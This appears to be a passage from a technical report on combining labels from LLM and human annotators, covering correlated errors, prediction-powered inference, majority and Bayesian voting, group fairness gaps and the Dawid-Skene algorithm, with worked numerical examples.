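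Choosing models from different companies may not reduce shared errors much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. But in Hossain and colleagues' tests, errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between leading models and weaker open models was only 0.07, but a vote that mixed the two kinds was less accurate than a vote of the three leading models alone (91.5% compared with 93.3%).

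A majority vote of many models can be less accurate than the best of them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions about Colombian law correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

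Some shared errors come from differences in definition. Wang and Song's four models all mislabelled the same 26 sentences, about 9.5 times as many as independent errors would produce. In 24 of these, the models labelled abuse as hateful even though it was not aimed at a protected group. The test's definition of hate speech requires such a target, so the models were all applying a broader definition.

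Agreement among annotators can make a wrong label look certain. Suppose that five annotators, each believed to be right 80% of the time, all call a comment toxic. A method that starts from even odds and assumes independent errors will give that label a 99.9% probability of being right. But if all five are reacting to the comment's dialect, their agreement may be almost no evidence of toxicity. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that under a persistent shared bias such methods can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. The annotators can be models, people or both, and we cannot tell from the labels alone whether they agree because they are right.

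### Correcting estimates with human labels

A random sample of human labels can correct a model's errors if the aim is to estimate a total or an average, such as the share of tweets that are offensive. The method is called prediction-powered inference (PPI), and Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the basic formula:

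corrected share = model's share − average of (model's label − human label) in the sample

Suppose that a model calls 30% of 10,000 tweets offensive. People label another 200 tweets drawn at random from the same source and call 19% of them offensive, while the model calls 31% of those 200 offensive. The model's estimate is 12 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 tweets is 18%. This correction works whatever the cause of the model's errors and doesn't require estimating its confusion matrix, but it doesn't change the labels of individual tweets.

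Mehrotra and colleagues calculated ranges that should contain the average human rating of offensiveness 95% of the time. Ranges based only on labels that GPT-5.2 produced without examples in the prompt contained the average in 12% of trials, while ranges corrected with PPI contained it in 95%. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that analyses with uncorrected labels reported effects that did not exist in 30% to 38% of cases, compared with an accepted rate of 5%. One related correction method restored the 5% rate with only 100 human labels.

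PPI saves little work, however, when the model is poor. If the model and the people in the example disagreed on 16% of the sample, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 2.8 from the 200 human labels alone. If they disagreed on only 6%, and the model's estimate was 2 points too high, the standard error would fall to about 1.8.

To compare item groups, an analyst needs a random sample from each, because subtracting the same 12 points from every group would leave the gap between them unchanged. The sample size needed depends on the smallest gap that matters. If the model and the people disagree on about 10% of texts, a gap of 0.091 equals two standard errors with about 100 human labels per group, while a gap of 0.012 reaches that threshold only with more than 5,000. Törnberg warns that checking models against small human samples is unlikely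 to reveal these biases. That is clearly true of the name gaps, but a few hundred labels could reveal the larger dialect gaps if the human labels were accurate.

PPI fails when the human labels have the same bias as the model. On average, the share calculated from the model's labels cancels out of the formula, leaving only the share calculated from human labels, so any error in the human labels carries over to the result. In the experiment by Sap and colleagues, people were less likely to say that tweets in African American English could offend someone when they were also shown the dialect. PPI would estimate the higher share if the labels came from people who saw only the text, and the lower share if they came from people who also saw the dialect. In both cases, the margin of error could be narrow, and the result wouldn't show that the other group would have answered differently.

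Human labels can also pick up the model's bias. Fang and colleagues describe saving time by having a strong model draft the reference labels and people check them. But people who check existing labels often leave mistakes in place, as the reviewers of building damage did. If they miss the model's mistakes, the difference between model and human labels will be too small, and so will the correction. People who label the sample without seeing the model's answers avoid this problem, but they may still share the model's bias.

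## What voting and weighting do to group differences

Prediction-powered inference corrects averages, but a project that needs a label for every item has to combine the votes on each one. Combining votes usually raises accuracy, though the gain can be much larger in one item group than in another.

### Five annotators in dry weather and in rain

Suppose annotators report whether a recording contains a vehicle. Each is right 80% of the time in dry weather and 60% of the time in rain, whether or not a vehicle is present, and their errors are independent within each condition. The table shows how often a majority vote is right. Its last column assumes that 30% of recordings in each condition contain a vehicle, so correct labels would have a parity gap of zero.

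| Annotators | Right, dry | Right, rain | Accuracy gap | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 60.0% | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 89.6% | 64.8% | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 94.2% | 68.3% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 98.0% | 73.3% | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 25 | 99.96% | 84.6% | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 101 | almost 100% | 97.9% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Voting improves the labels in both conditions, but the accuracy gap between them grows until there are five annotators, then shrinks. The equalised odds gap equals the accuracy gap here because the annotators make false positives and false negatives at the same rate.

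The reason is that extra votes matter only when the existing vote is close. Two new annotators can overturn a majority of one, but not a larger one. Going from 2m − 1 annotators to 2m + 1 raises the accuracy of the vote by

(2p − 1) × C(2m − 1, m) × [p(1 − p)]^m

where p is each annotator's accuracy and C(2m − 1, m) is the number of ways to choose m annotators from 2m − 1. The factor 2p − 1 is three times as large in dry weather (0.6) as in rain (0.2), so the first extra votes help more there. But p(1 − p) is smaller in dry weather (0.16 compared with 0.24), and its power shrinks faster as m grows, because close votes soon become rare. Going from one annotator to three adds twice as much accuracy in dry weather as in rain. From five to seven, rain gains slightly more.

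Even when voting narrows the accuracy gap between groups, nearly all the remaining errors can fall in one group. If half the recordings are from rainy weather, they account for two thirds of the errors when one annotator labels each recording, 85% when five annotators vote, and more than 99% when 25 vote. Rainy recordings would need about 60 annotators to match the accuracy that five achieve on dry ones.

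Research on combining trained models has found that it widens some gaps between groups and narrows others. In *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) averaged the predictions of ten neural networks, which is similar to voting. When the networks judged from photographs whether people were at least 40 years old, averaging raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points and widened the parity gap between men and women by the same amount. Most of the widening came from adding the second network. Other gaps barely changed or narrowed slightly, including the parity gaps on chest X-rays. Schweighofer and colleagues attribute the uneven benefit to networks disagreeing more in some groups than in others, so that averaging can correct more errors in those groups.

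*FAIR-Ensemble* (2023) reports that combining networks mostly helped the worse-off group, raising accuracy by more than 10 points on the kinds of image the networks recognised worst and by about 4 points on those they recognised best. A group with high accuracy has little left to gain, so the other group can catch up, as rain does in the table after five annotators.

### When more votes make the wrong answer certain

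If each annotator's accuracy in rain is 40% instead of 60%, voting makes the labels worse. The majority vote is right 32% of the time with five annotators, 15% with 25, and 2% with 101. In dry weather the vote still approaches perfect accuracy as annotators are added, so the accuracy gap between dry weather and rain approaches 100 percentage points.

An annotator's average accuracy can hide this problem when errors lean towards one label. Suppose annotators recognise 95% of the toxic comments that mention a minority but also label 55% of the harmless ones as toxic. If half of these comments are toxic, each annotator is right 70% of the time, well above one half. Yet a majority of five mislabels 59% of the harmless comments, and a majority of 25 mislabels 69%. Voting helps only if accuracy exceeds one half for each true label in each item group.

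Majority voting widens small differences in error rates especially fast when the rates lie on either side of one half. If annotators wrongly label as toxic 55% of harmless comments that mention a minority and 45% of other harmless comments, the gap in false positive rates is 10 percentage points with one annotator, 19 with five and 39 with 25. In a large enough crowd, the majority labels nearly every harmless comment that mentions a minority as toxic and nearly every other harmless comment correctly. If the rates were 40% and 20%, the gap would eventually disappear as more annotators voted, because both rates are below one half.

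### Weights that depend on the context

Majority vote ignores differences in accuracy. Bayesian aggregation uses them, and its weights follow from Bayes' rule. Let b be the base rate in the item's group and p_r the accuracy of annotator r in that group. Before anyone votes, the odds that the true label is positive are b/(1 − b). A positive vote from annotator r multiplies those odds by p_r/(1 − p_r), and a negative vote divides them by the same number. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

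ln(odds) = ln(b / (1 − b)) + Σ v_r × ln(p_r / (1 − p_r))

where v_r is 1 for a positive vote and −1 for a negative one. The combined label is positive if the total is above zero. The formula requires annotators to err independently once the true label and the context are fixed.

Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit these weights to Nitzan and Paroush and give a short proof that no rule makes fewer errors when the base rate is one half. Any set of votes could have come from either true label, and the annotators who are right under one label are wrong under the other. The weighted sum always picks the more probable label, so a rule that sometimes picks differently can only do worse.

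| Accuracy in this context | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.41 |

An annotator who is right 90% of the time counts as much as 11 who are right 55% of the time, and one who guesses at random has no influence. Gao, Lu and Zhou (2016) point out in *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing* that annotators who are usually wrong are still useful, because a negative weight reverses their votes. For five annotators who are each right 40% of the time in rain, this reversal would raise their combined accuracy from 32% to 68%.

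A single weight for each annotator cannot adapt in this way. Suppose a camera is right 90% of the time in dry weather and 55% in rain, while two radars are each right 60% of the time in both conditions, with a base rate of one half. If the two conditions are equally common, the camera's average accuracy is 72.5%, which gives it a weight of 0.97. The radars' combined weight is only 0.81, so the weighted vote always matches the camera, even in rain.

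| Rule | Right, dry | Right, rain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 79.2% | 62.4% | 0.17 |
| One average weight per annotator | 90.0% | 55.0% | 0.35 |
| Weights specific to the weather | 90.0% | 62.4% | 0.28 |

Compared with majority vote, the average weight lowers accuracy in rain by 7 points and doubles the accuracy gap between dry weather and rain. Weather-specific weights give the best accuracy in both conditions, but the gap is still wider than with majority vote because the camera helps only in dry weather. Improving one group's labels can therefore widen the gap without making the other group's labels worse.

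In dry weather, majority vote is less accurate than the camera alone, because the two radars can outvote it. Similarly, *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) found that an equal vote of three language models beat the best of the three in only about 10% of the combinations tested. This was despite at least one other model always answering some questions correctly that the best one got wrong.

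When annotators wrongly choose one label more often than the other, positive and negative votes need different weights. A positive vote has weight ln(TPR / FPR) and a negative vote ln((1 − FPR) / (1 − TPR)), where TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate. For the comments that mention a minority, where these rates are 95% and 55%, a "toxic" vote has weight 0.55 and a "harmless" vote 2.20, so one "harmless" vote slightly outweighs four "toxic" ones. If half of these comments are toxic, weighted voting with five annotators is right 86% of the time, compared with 70% for majority vote.

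### What weights cannot fix

In the main example with dry weather and rain, all annotators are equally accurate within each condition, so their weights are equal. With a base rate of one half, Bayesian aggregation is then identical to majority vote, and the accuracy gap with five annotators remains 0.26.

With a base rate of 30%, the two rules differ in rain. The total starts at ln(0.3 / 0.7), or −0.85, and each vote in rain moves it by 0.41, up for "vehicle" and down against it. A 4–1 majority for "vehicle" brings the total above zero, but a 3–2 majority does not. In dry weather each vote moves the total by 1.39, so a 3–2 majority is enough.

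| Five annotators, base rate 30% | True positive rate | False positive rate | Right | Labelled positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, either rule | 0.94 | 0.06 | 94.2% | 32% |
| Rain, majority vote | 0.68 | 0.32 | 68.3% | 43% |
| Rain, Bayesian aggregation | 0.34 | 0.09 | 74.0% | 16% |

Bayesian aggregation is nearly 6 points more accurate in rain, but it misses two thirds of the vehicles there. The gap in true positive rates between dry weather and rain grows from 0.26 to 0.61. The parity gap grows from 0.10 to 0.16 and changes direction, since rainy recordings now get too few positive labels instead of too many. The rule minimises the total number of errors, counting a missed vehicle and a false alarm equally. Where the votes give little information, it relies on the base rate, so it mostly gives the more common label. The same would happen to a group of patients whose disease is rare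 and hard to recognise.

The weights also depend on accuracies that an organisation must estimate. An annotator whose true accuracy is 80% could easily score 72% or 88% on 25 gold tasks, which would change the weight from 1.39 to 0.94 or 1.99. A perfect score would give an infinite weight. When there are very few gold tasks, Berend and Kontorovich propose using the estimated accuracy minus one half as the weight. This can't become infinite, but it makes poor use of a single highly accurate annotator.

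### What happens as the crowd grows

Singer and colleagues use the work of Gao and colleagues to show when a growing crowd removes the difference between the combined labels and the true ones. For an item with group a and other features x, the probability that R annotators produce a wrong combined label is at most e^(−R × K(a, x)). For Bayesian aggregation,

K(a, x) = average over annotators of −ln(2√(p_r(1 − p_r)))

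Majority vote has a different formula for K, which gives the same value when all annotators are equally accurate and a smaller value otherwise. In the main example, K is 0.223 in dry weather and 0.020 in rain. Gao and colleagues prove that no rule can achieve a faster rate in the long run, so reaching the same very low error rate takes about 11 times as many annotators in rain as in dry weather.

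Singer and colleagues then bound the effect on the parity gap:

|gap in combined labels − gap in true labels| ≤ sum over the two groups of the average of e^(−R × K(a, x))

If K stays above a fixed positive value in both groups, the right-hand side approaches zero exponentially fast. The parity gap then approaches the gap in the true labels, which may not be zero. If 30% of dry recordings and 10% of rainy ones contain a vehicle, the gap approaches 0.20 as the labels become correct.

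The formula gives only a loose upper bound on the difference for small crowds. In the main example, the bound for five annotators is 1.23, although the difference can't exceed 1. For 25 annotators, the bound is 0.60, ten times the actual difference of 0.06.

The two rules converge under different conditions. For majority vote, Singer and colleagues count the share of good annotators, g, whose accuracy is always at least 1/2 + ε, and the share of bad ones, h, whose accuracy is below one half but always at least C. The vote converges if, as the crowd grows,

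g(1 + 2ε) + 2Ch > 1

and the left-hand side does not approach 1. Halving both sides makes the condition easier to interpret. It requires the average accuracy to stay above one half even if all annotators are only as accurate as their category guarantees, with zero accuracy for anyone who is neither good nor bad. If the bad annotators may always be wrong (C = 0), then more than 62.5% of the crowd must be good when "good" means 80% accuracy, and more than 83% when it means 60%.

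This condition is stricter than necessary. If 60% of annotators are right 80% of the time and the rest guess at random, the left-hand side is only 0.96, because the formula leaves out the guessers' correct labels. But the average accuracy is 68%, and majority vote still converges. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) gives a simpler condition for annotators who are equally accurate for every true label: with two labels, average accuracy must stay above one half as the crowd grows. Under contextual bias, an analyst has to check this condition separately in each item group.

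Bayesian aggregation converges if the sum of (p_r − 1/2)² over all annotators grows without limit, where p_r is annotator r's accuracy. An annotator with 40% accuracy contributes as much to this sum as one with 60%, because the rule can reverse the less accurate annotator's votes. The condition fails only if nearly all annotators are so close to guessing that even an unlimited number of them adds little information. This condition is much weaker than the one for majority vote, but Bayesian aggregation requires knowing every annotator's accuracy in each context beforehand.

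### Does a small crowd accumulate bias?

Singer and colleagues also give a limit on majority vote's parity gap that does not use the annotators' accuracies:

parity gap of the vote ≤ 0.4688 × (sum of the annotators' parity gaps) / √V

V is the smaller of two totals, one for each group. Each total is the sum of l_r(1 − l_r) over the annotators, where l_r is the share of the group's items that annotator r labels positive. One annotator's vote changes the result only when the others are evenly split. *A sharp uniform bound for the distribution of sums of Bernoulli trials* (2008) proves that the chance of any particular vote count, including an even split, is at most 0.4688 divided by the standard deviation of the count. Multiplying this bound by each annotator's parity gap and adding up the results gives the limit.

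If every annotator has the same gap, the sum grows in proportion to R and √V in proportion to √R, so the upper limit grows in proportion to √R. In their slides, Singer and colleagues conclude that majority vote is "a bias accumulator, not a filter" when the crowd is small. But the actual gap can fall while its upper limit rises, as it does in the main example.

| Annotators | Limit from the formula | Actual parity gap |
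|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 25 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| 101 | 0.78 | 0.01 |

The proof also wrongly treats votes as independent once the item's group is known. They are independent only if the true label is known too, because votes on the same item all depend on whether it contains a vehicle. Suppose that 30% of dry recordings and 10% of rainy ones contain a vehicle, and that annotators are 90% accurate in dry weather and 70% accurate in rain. Every annotator then labels 34% of recordings positive in both conditions, so each individual parity gap is zero and the formula gives a gap of zero for the vote too. The vote's actual gap is 0.07 with five annotators, and it approaches 0.20 as more are added, as Singer and colleagues' own convergence result implies.

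The limit does hold when votes depend on the group and not on the true label. If annotators label 55% of one group and 45% of the other as positive regardless of the truth, the gap under majority vote grows from 0.10 with one annotator to 0.19 with five and 0.39 with 25, close to the formula's limits of 0.21 and 0.47. Whether majority vote also accumulates bias in a real crowd depends on the annotators' error rates, which cannot be determined from their parity gaps alone.

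### Checking the simulation

Singer and colleagues tested their results on artificial data with 3 to 40 annotators. Half the items in each group were truly positive. Annotators' accuracies were spread evenly between 50% and 100% on one group and between 60% and 100% on the other. They report that majority vote amplified the bias when there were fewer than 15 annotators. As the number of annotators grew, the vote's parity gap approached that of the true labels.

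This design, however, has no parity gap to amplify. The annotators show only unequal noise, which creates no gap when the base rate is one half. The same is true of a majority vote among any odd number of them, so the expected gap is zero for 3, 5 and 15 annotators.

Ties explain part of the reported effect. The crowds of 8, 10, 20 and 40 annotators can split evenly, and the voting rule counts a tie as positive. Ties are more common in the group with lower accuracy, so that group gets more positive labels. On average, this creates a gap of about 2.0 percentage points with 8 annotators, 1.6 with 10 and 0.4 with 20. Breaking ties at random would remove this gap.

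Chance probably contributes too. With 2,000 items, the number in another of their simulations, the gap measured with three annotators would typically be about one point above or below the gap in the true labels. As more annotators are added, the combined labels become nearly identical to the true ones, so this difference also shrinks, which can look like bias fading away.

In a second version, the annotators were mostly wrong, with accuracies from 20% to 60% in one group and from 10% to 60% in the other. Majority vote's parity gap did not converge. Ties would again create a gap, this time of about two points for all four even-sized crowds. Without ties, the expected gap would be zero even though most of the labels were wrong. In a third version, where accuracies ranged from 49% to 51%, majority vote's gap converged, although the labels it produced were little better than chance.

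A base rate other than one half would make the test more informative, but voting would still do little to amplify the parity gap at these accuracies. With a base rate of 30% in both groups, the average gap would be 0.020 for one annotator, 0.021 for three and 0.018 for five.

### Voting and weighting in real crowds

Lazier and colleagues examined how combining labels affects group differences in Crowd Judgment, a set of online participants' predictions about whether defendants would reoffend. They found that accurate participants can have large parity gaps between racial groups. The average gap was 0.40 for participants who were right 70% to 80% of the time and 0.49 for those who were right 40% to 50% of the time.

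These gaps exaggerate the participants' bias. Each participant judged only 50 defendants, so someone who answered at random would show an average gap of about 0.11 if the defendants were split evenly between the groups. More importantly, the recorded base rates differ by about 0.20, so a perfect participant would also show a gap of that size. Lazier and colleagues found that unfair participants outnumbered fair ones for a large proportion of the defendants when the threshold for "unfair" was 0.2, but that threshold would often classify a perfect participant as unfair.

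Removing the participants classified as unfair lowered the accuracy of the vote and left some defendants without labels. Lazier and colleagues explain that many of the excluded participants were accurate. A measure based on error rates would be less likely to exclude people for labelling correctly, but it needs the true labels and is just as unreliable with small samples.

They then compared majority vote with Dawid-Skene and Learning from Crowds (the two-coin model), which estimate each annotator's error rates from the labels alone, without using the defendant's group.

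| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.658 | 0.166 | 0.120 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.663 | 0.183 | 0.136 |
| Learning from Crowds | 0.664 | 0.184 | 0.142 |

The improvement in accuracy is five or six defendants out of 1,000. Lazier and colleagues say the more advanced methods seem to make unfairness worse. The parity gaps do not support this, because they move closer to the 0.20 gap in the recorded outcomes. The equalised odds gaps support it better, but their increase of about 0.02 is small for a data set of this size.

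In this study, voting seems to have left the gaps between Black and white defendants about the same or made them slightly smaller. The results do not support the slides by Singer and colleagues, which cite the study as evidence that combining labels amplifies biases that annotators share. The error rates that Mallari and colleagues calculated for individual answers imply a parity gap of about 0.17 to 0.19, and the larger gap in error rates is about 0.14 to 0.16. With majority vote, these gaps are 0.166 and 0.120. The comparison is rough because the two papers may have grouped defendants differently.

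Voting also did little to improve accuracy. The vote of 20 participants was right 66% of the time. It would have been right about 86% of the time if each participant had been right 62% of the time and their errors had been independent. Participants saw the same short descriptions and probably relied on the same details, such as age and past convictions, so they were wrong about the same defendants. Calculations that assume independence, including those for dry weather and rain, give the best result voting can achieve at the stated accuracies.

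The results for Jigsaw, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, are harder to use. Lazier and colleagues report a parity gap of 0.607 for majority vote but an equalised odds gap of only 0.016. Both can be true only if the share of toxic comments differs between the two groups by about 60 percentage points or more. Singer and colleagues, who used comments from the same source, report lower parity gaps for them than for their other data sets. The figure of 0.607 may be a mistake, so it is not a sound basis for any conclusion.

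Training on combined labels instead of the recorded outcomes lowers accuracy more for some kinds of model than for others. On Crowd Judgment, Lazier and colleagues found that logistic regression lost 2.6 to 2.9 percentage points, depending on how the labels were combined, and random forests lost 6.0 to 7.6. Logistic regression may have lost less because it fits a simple overall pattern, while a random forest can fit individual wrong labels more closely. Majority vote caused the smallest loss for both, so the slightly more accurate labels from the other methods did not produce better models.

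Lazier and colleagues also conclude that training on combined labels made the models less fair, with differences of 0.04 to 0.06 in the parity gap and 0.05 to 0.08 in the equalised odds gap. But they define each difference as the gap for the model trained on recorded outcomes minus the gap for the model trained on combined labels, so the positive numbers, taken literally, mean that combined labels made the gaps smaller. This would be plausible for the parity gap, since the combined labels have a smaller gap than the recorded outcomes. It is therefore unclear whether training on combined labels made the models more or less fair, although the loss of accuracy is clear.

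## Estimating group-specific accuracy without the true labels

Weighted voting needs each annotator's error rates in each item group, and organisations seldom have enough true labels to measure them. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method estimates these rates from the annotators' labels alone, using the pattern of agreement between annotators. It can work well when annotators make mistakes independently, but no calculation based only on their labels can detect mistakes that they all make on the same items.

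### The Dawid-Skene algorithm in one item group

The algorithm estimates the true labels and each annotator's error rates together, using expectation-maximisation (EM). It starts from a guess at the labels and counts each annotator's errors against that guess. It then uses the resulting error rates and Bayes' rule to find the most probable true labels, and repeats the two steps. To get separate error rates for each item group, an analyst runs the algorithm on one group at a time.

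Let q_i be the current estimate of the probability that item i is positive. Majority vote can be used for the first estimate, which sets every q_i to 1 or 0. Each round then has two steps.

1. Estimate the error rates. An annotator's true positive rate is the sum of q_i over the items the annotator labelled positive, divided by the sum of q_i over all the items the annotator labelled. The false positive rate is the same calculation with 1 − q_i in place of q_i. The base rate is the average of q_i.
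2. Update the labels. Start from the odds that the base rate implies. Multiply them by TPR / FPR for each positive vote and by (1 − TPR) / (1 − FPR) for each negative vote, then convert the result back into a probability, which is the new q_i.

The rounds continue until the numbers stop changing. Ibrahim and colleagues note that computing time grows only in proportion to the amount of data, but that the algorithm may settle on a solution that is better than those close to it, though not the best overall. A poor first guess can therefore lead to a poor result.

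Suppose that three sensor systems, A, B and C, label 200 recordings made in rain, with the invented counts below.

| Votes | Majority for "vehicle" | Majority for "no vehicle" |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 45 | 45 |
| A disagrees with B and C | 13 | 13 |
| B disagrees with A and C | 21 | 21 |
| C disagrees with A and B | 21 | 21 |

Of the 100 recordings with a majority for "vehicle", A voted with the majority on 87, and B and C on 79 each. The counts are the same for the 100 recordings with the opposite majority, so the first estimates of accuracy are 87%, 79% and 79%, with a base rate of one half. If only A labelled a recording "vehicle", the odds that this label is correct are (0.87 / 0.13) × (0.21 / 0.79)², or 0.47, which is a probability of 32%, compared with zero under majority vote.

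In the second round, the estimates fall to 85% for A and 74% for B and C, and the probability for that recording rises to 41%. It passes 50% in the seventh round, after which A's vote outweighs those of B and C combined. The accuracies settle at 90%, 70% and 70%. These estimates are correct, because sensors with exactly those accuracies would on average produce the counts in the table. The algorithm's labels are right 90% of the time, compared with 87% for majority vote.

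Suppose A and B swap accuracies in dry weather, so that B is right 90% of the time and A only 70%. A separate run on 200 dry recordings would detect the swap. A single run on all 400 recordings would estimate 78% for both A and B and 71% for C. Any two sensors would then outvote the third, and accuracy would stay at 87% in both conditions.

The algorithm often improves accuracy on real data too, although these gains are not reported by item group. On three sets of labels from Amazon Mechanical Turk, Ibrahim and colleagues report lower error rates than with majority vote: 30.0% instead of 34.9% on whether documents were relevant to a search, 12.0% instead of 21.3% on photographs of birds, and 7.3% instead of 10.3% on whether one sentence follows from another. On the predictions of reoffending, the algorithm gained only half a percentage point.

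### Three annotators, separate errors, better than chance

A short calculation shows why three annotators can be enough. If two annotators are right with probabilities p and s, whatever the true label, and err independently, then

2 × (share of items on which they agree) − 1 = (2p − 1)(2s − 1)

In the rainy recordings, A agrees with B on 66% of items and with C on 66%, while B and C agree on 58%. The pairwise products of 2p − 1 are therefore 0.32, 0.32 and 0.16. The only positive values that fit all three are 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B and C, which give the accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70%. Two annotators would give only one equation for two unknowns.

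The result extends to full confusion matrices. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, three annotators are enough if they label sufficiently many of the same items, err independently given the true label, and have non-singular confusion matrices. For yes-or-no labels, the last condition means that an annotator's true and false positive rates must differ. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) also finds that yes-or-no questions need at least three labels per item, and shows that one label per item is not enough to identify the error rates without further assumptions. All these conditions must hold within each item group. For example, three sensors that work in dry weather are not enough in rain if one of them then answers at random.

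The algorithm can succeed where majority vote fails. If annotators call 95% of toxic comments and 55% of harmless ones toxic, a majority vote will tend to mislabel the harmless comments. But because the two rates differ, the algorithm can estimate them from the pattern of disagreement.

The equations have a second solution, however, because −0.8, −0.4 and −0.4 give the same three products. Sensors that are right 10%, 30% and 30% of the time would therefore produce exactly the same table, and the labels cannot be used to tell which solution is true. Starting from majority vote leads the algorithm to the solution in which the annotators are mostly right, so if they are mostly wrong, it assigns the two labels the wrong way round.

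This can happen in one item group and not in another. Suppose hateful comments about a small community use code words that outsiders miss, while its members' harmless comments contain slurs they use among themselves. Three annotators may then be right only 30% of the time on these comments and 70% of the time on all others. Estimating accuracy separately for each group would give 70% in both. The combined labels would be right 22% of the time on the first group and 78% on the second, but nothing in the output would show which group was which.

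A swap also changes the estimated base rate. If 20% of the comments are hateful, the swapped solution estimates 80%, which should alert a moderator, but if the base rate is near one half, the estimate barely changes and the swap is hard to notice. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest assuming that every annotator is more often right than wrong, or relying on one annotator known to be better than chance. Under contextual bias, that annotator must be better than chance in the specific group, and a good record on other groups does not prove this.

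### Why agreement is no evidence against shared bias

Independence is the hardest condition to satisfy. The table shows two accounts of the same labels, using a hypothetical set of 100 comments about a minority and any number of annotators.

| | Shared bias | No bias |
|---|---|---|
| Truly toxic | 50 | 65 |
| Truly harmless | 50 | 35 |
| Toxic comments that every annotator calls toxic | 50 | 65 |
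| Harmless comments that every annotator calls toxic | 15 | 0 |
| Labelled toxic by everyone | 65 | 65 |
| Labelled harmless by everyone | 35 | 35 |
| Annotators' accuracy | 85% | 100% |

Under the first account, half of the comments are toxic, and every annotator labels those correctly but also calls the same 30% of the harmless ones toxic. Under the second, 65% are toxic and the annotators make no errors. Every comment gets the same labels under both accounts, so any method that uses only the labels must give the same answer in both cases. Dawid-Skene will estimate a base rate of 65% and perfect annotators, even if more annotators are added, because they would repeat the same votes.

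If the annotators instead made their mistakes independently, the algorithm could use their disagreements to estimate the error rate. Three annotators who each called a random 30% of the harmless comments toxic would disagree on 63% of them. The algorithm measures how far each annotator departs from the group's shared judgments. If annotators share the bias in the table and each also mistakenly gives the opposite of the label they believe is right on a random 10% of comments, the algorithm will estimate their accuracy at 90%, when it is actually 78%.

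Comparing item groups does not help, because toxicity may really differ between them.

More elaborate models relax the assumption that annotators err independently, but they still have this limit. Ibrahim and colleagues describe methods that group annotators whose errors are correlated, such as people with the same training or neighbouring sensors, and then treat each cluster somewhat like a single annotator. In a simulation with 80 annotators in four clusters, these methods were more accurate than those that ignored the clusters. They still need several clusters that err independently of one another, and if everyone shares a bias, there is only one cluster. *Learning from Crowds by Modeling Common Confusions* (2020) adds a confusion matrix that all annotators share, so that each label can come from either a personal or a common source of error. But the account without bias already fits the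 labels in the table perfectly, so fitting such a model gives no reason to prefer the account with bias.

### Gold tasks and matched items

Gold tasks resolve the ambiguity because their answers do not come from the crowd. If annotators call 30% of harmless comments about a minority toxic, the chance that they label 20 such comments without making this error is less than one in 1,000. Estimating the error rate precisely takes more gold tasks. The organisation has to draw them from every item group, and their answers must come from someone who does not share the crowd's bias. Experts who learned to judge comments from the same guidelines may share it.

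Gold tasks can have little effect on the estimates if an analyst fixes q_i at its known value for them and runs the algorithm on all the tasks together, because tasks with guessed labels far outnumber them. Suppose that every annotator labels the same 1,300 of 2,000 ordinary comments toxic and the other 700 harmless, and that each also labels six of 20 gold comments toxic, although all 20 are known to be harmless. The algorithm treats the 700 unanimous "harmless" labels as correct, so it estimates a false positive rate of 6/720, or 0.8%. The rate on the gold tasks alone is 30%. An analyst should therefore compare the rates on the gold tasks with the algorithm's estimates before combining the two.

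Matched items, like Törnberg's pairs of texts, can expose a shared bias without any true labels. In 2020, Ghai and colleagues proposed measuring each crowd worker's bias with questions that repeat an item and change only a feature such as gender or race. If the crowd in the table calls 65% of the comments toxic when they mention the minority, but only 50% when the same comments mention someone else, the account that assumes no bias must be wrong.

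Measuring this effect in one worker takes many pairs. Suppose a worker switches from "harmless" to "toxic" on 12% of pairs when the minority is mentioned, and from "toxic" to "harmless" on 2%. The net effect is 10 percentage points, and with 50 pairs its standard error is about 5 points. Those 50 pairs require 100 labels, twice as many as each participant gave in the experiment on reoffending. Averaging over the crowd needs far fewer pairs per person, but it doesn't show differences between workers.

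Matched items also miss errors that come through other features. In Mallari and colleagues' study, changing only the race on a defendant's file hardly affected the answers, although false positive rates differed by race. A project that tested its annotators only with matched files would have found almost no problem. Some attributes are also hard to change in isolation. For example, showing a doctor the same patient's rash on lighter skin would also change what the doctor sees of the disease.

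### Borrowing strength when labels are scarce

Running the algorithm separately in each group leaves fewer labels for each estimate. There can be too few labels even without item groups. Chen, Feng and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding the Essence*, describe a data set of 1,000 labels in which 38 annotators sorted 100 items into five categories. Fitting one confusion matrix per annotator requires estimating 760 unknowns. The Dawid-Skene algorithm was right on 41% of the items and majority vote on 35%, but three refinements of the algorithm that add structure reached only 33%.

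Chen and colleagues reduce the number of unknowns by estimating a few confusion matrices that all annotators share and describing each annotator as a mixture of them. With two shared matrices, the same data set has about 80 unknowns instead of 760. They report an average gain in accuracy of about 3% over the best earlier methods on 11 real data sets. The model allows for uneven accuracy, because an annotator can follow one matrix on some items and the other on the rest, but it does not link the matrices to item groups.

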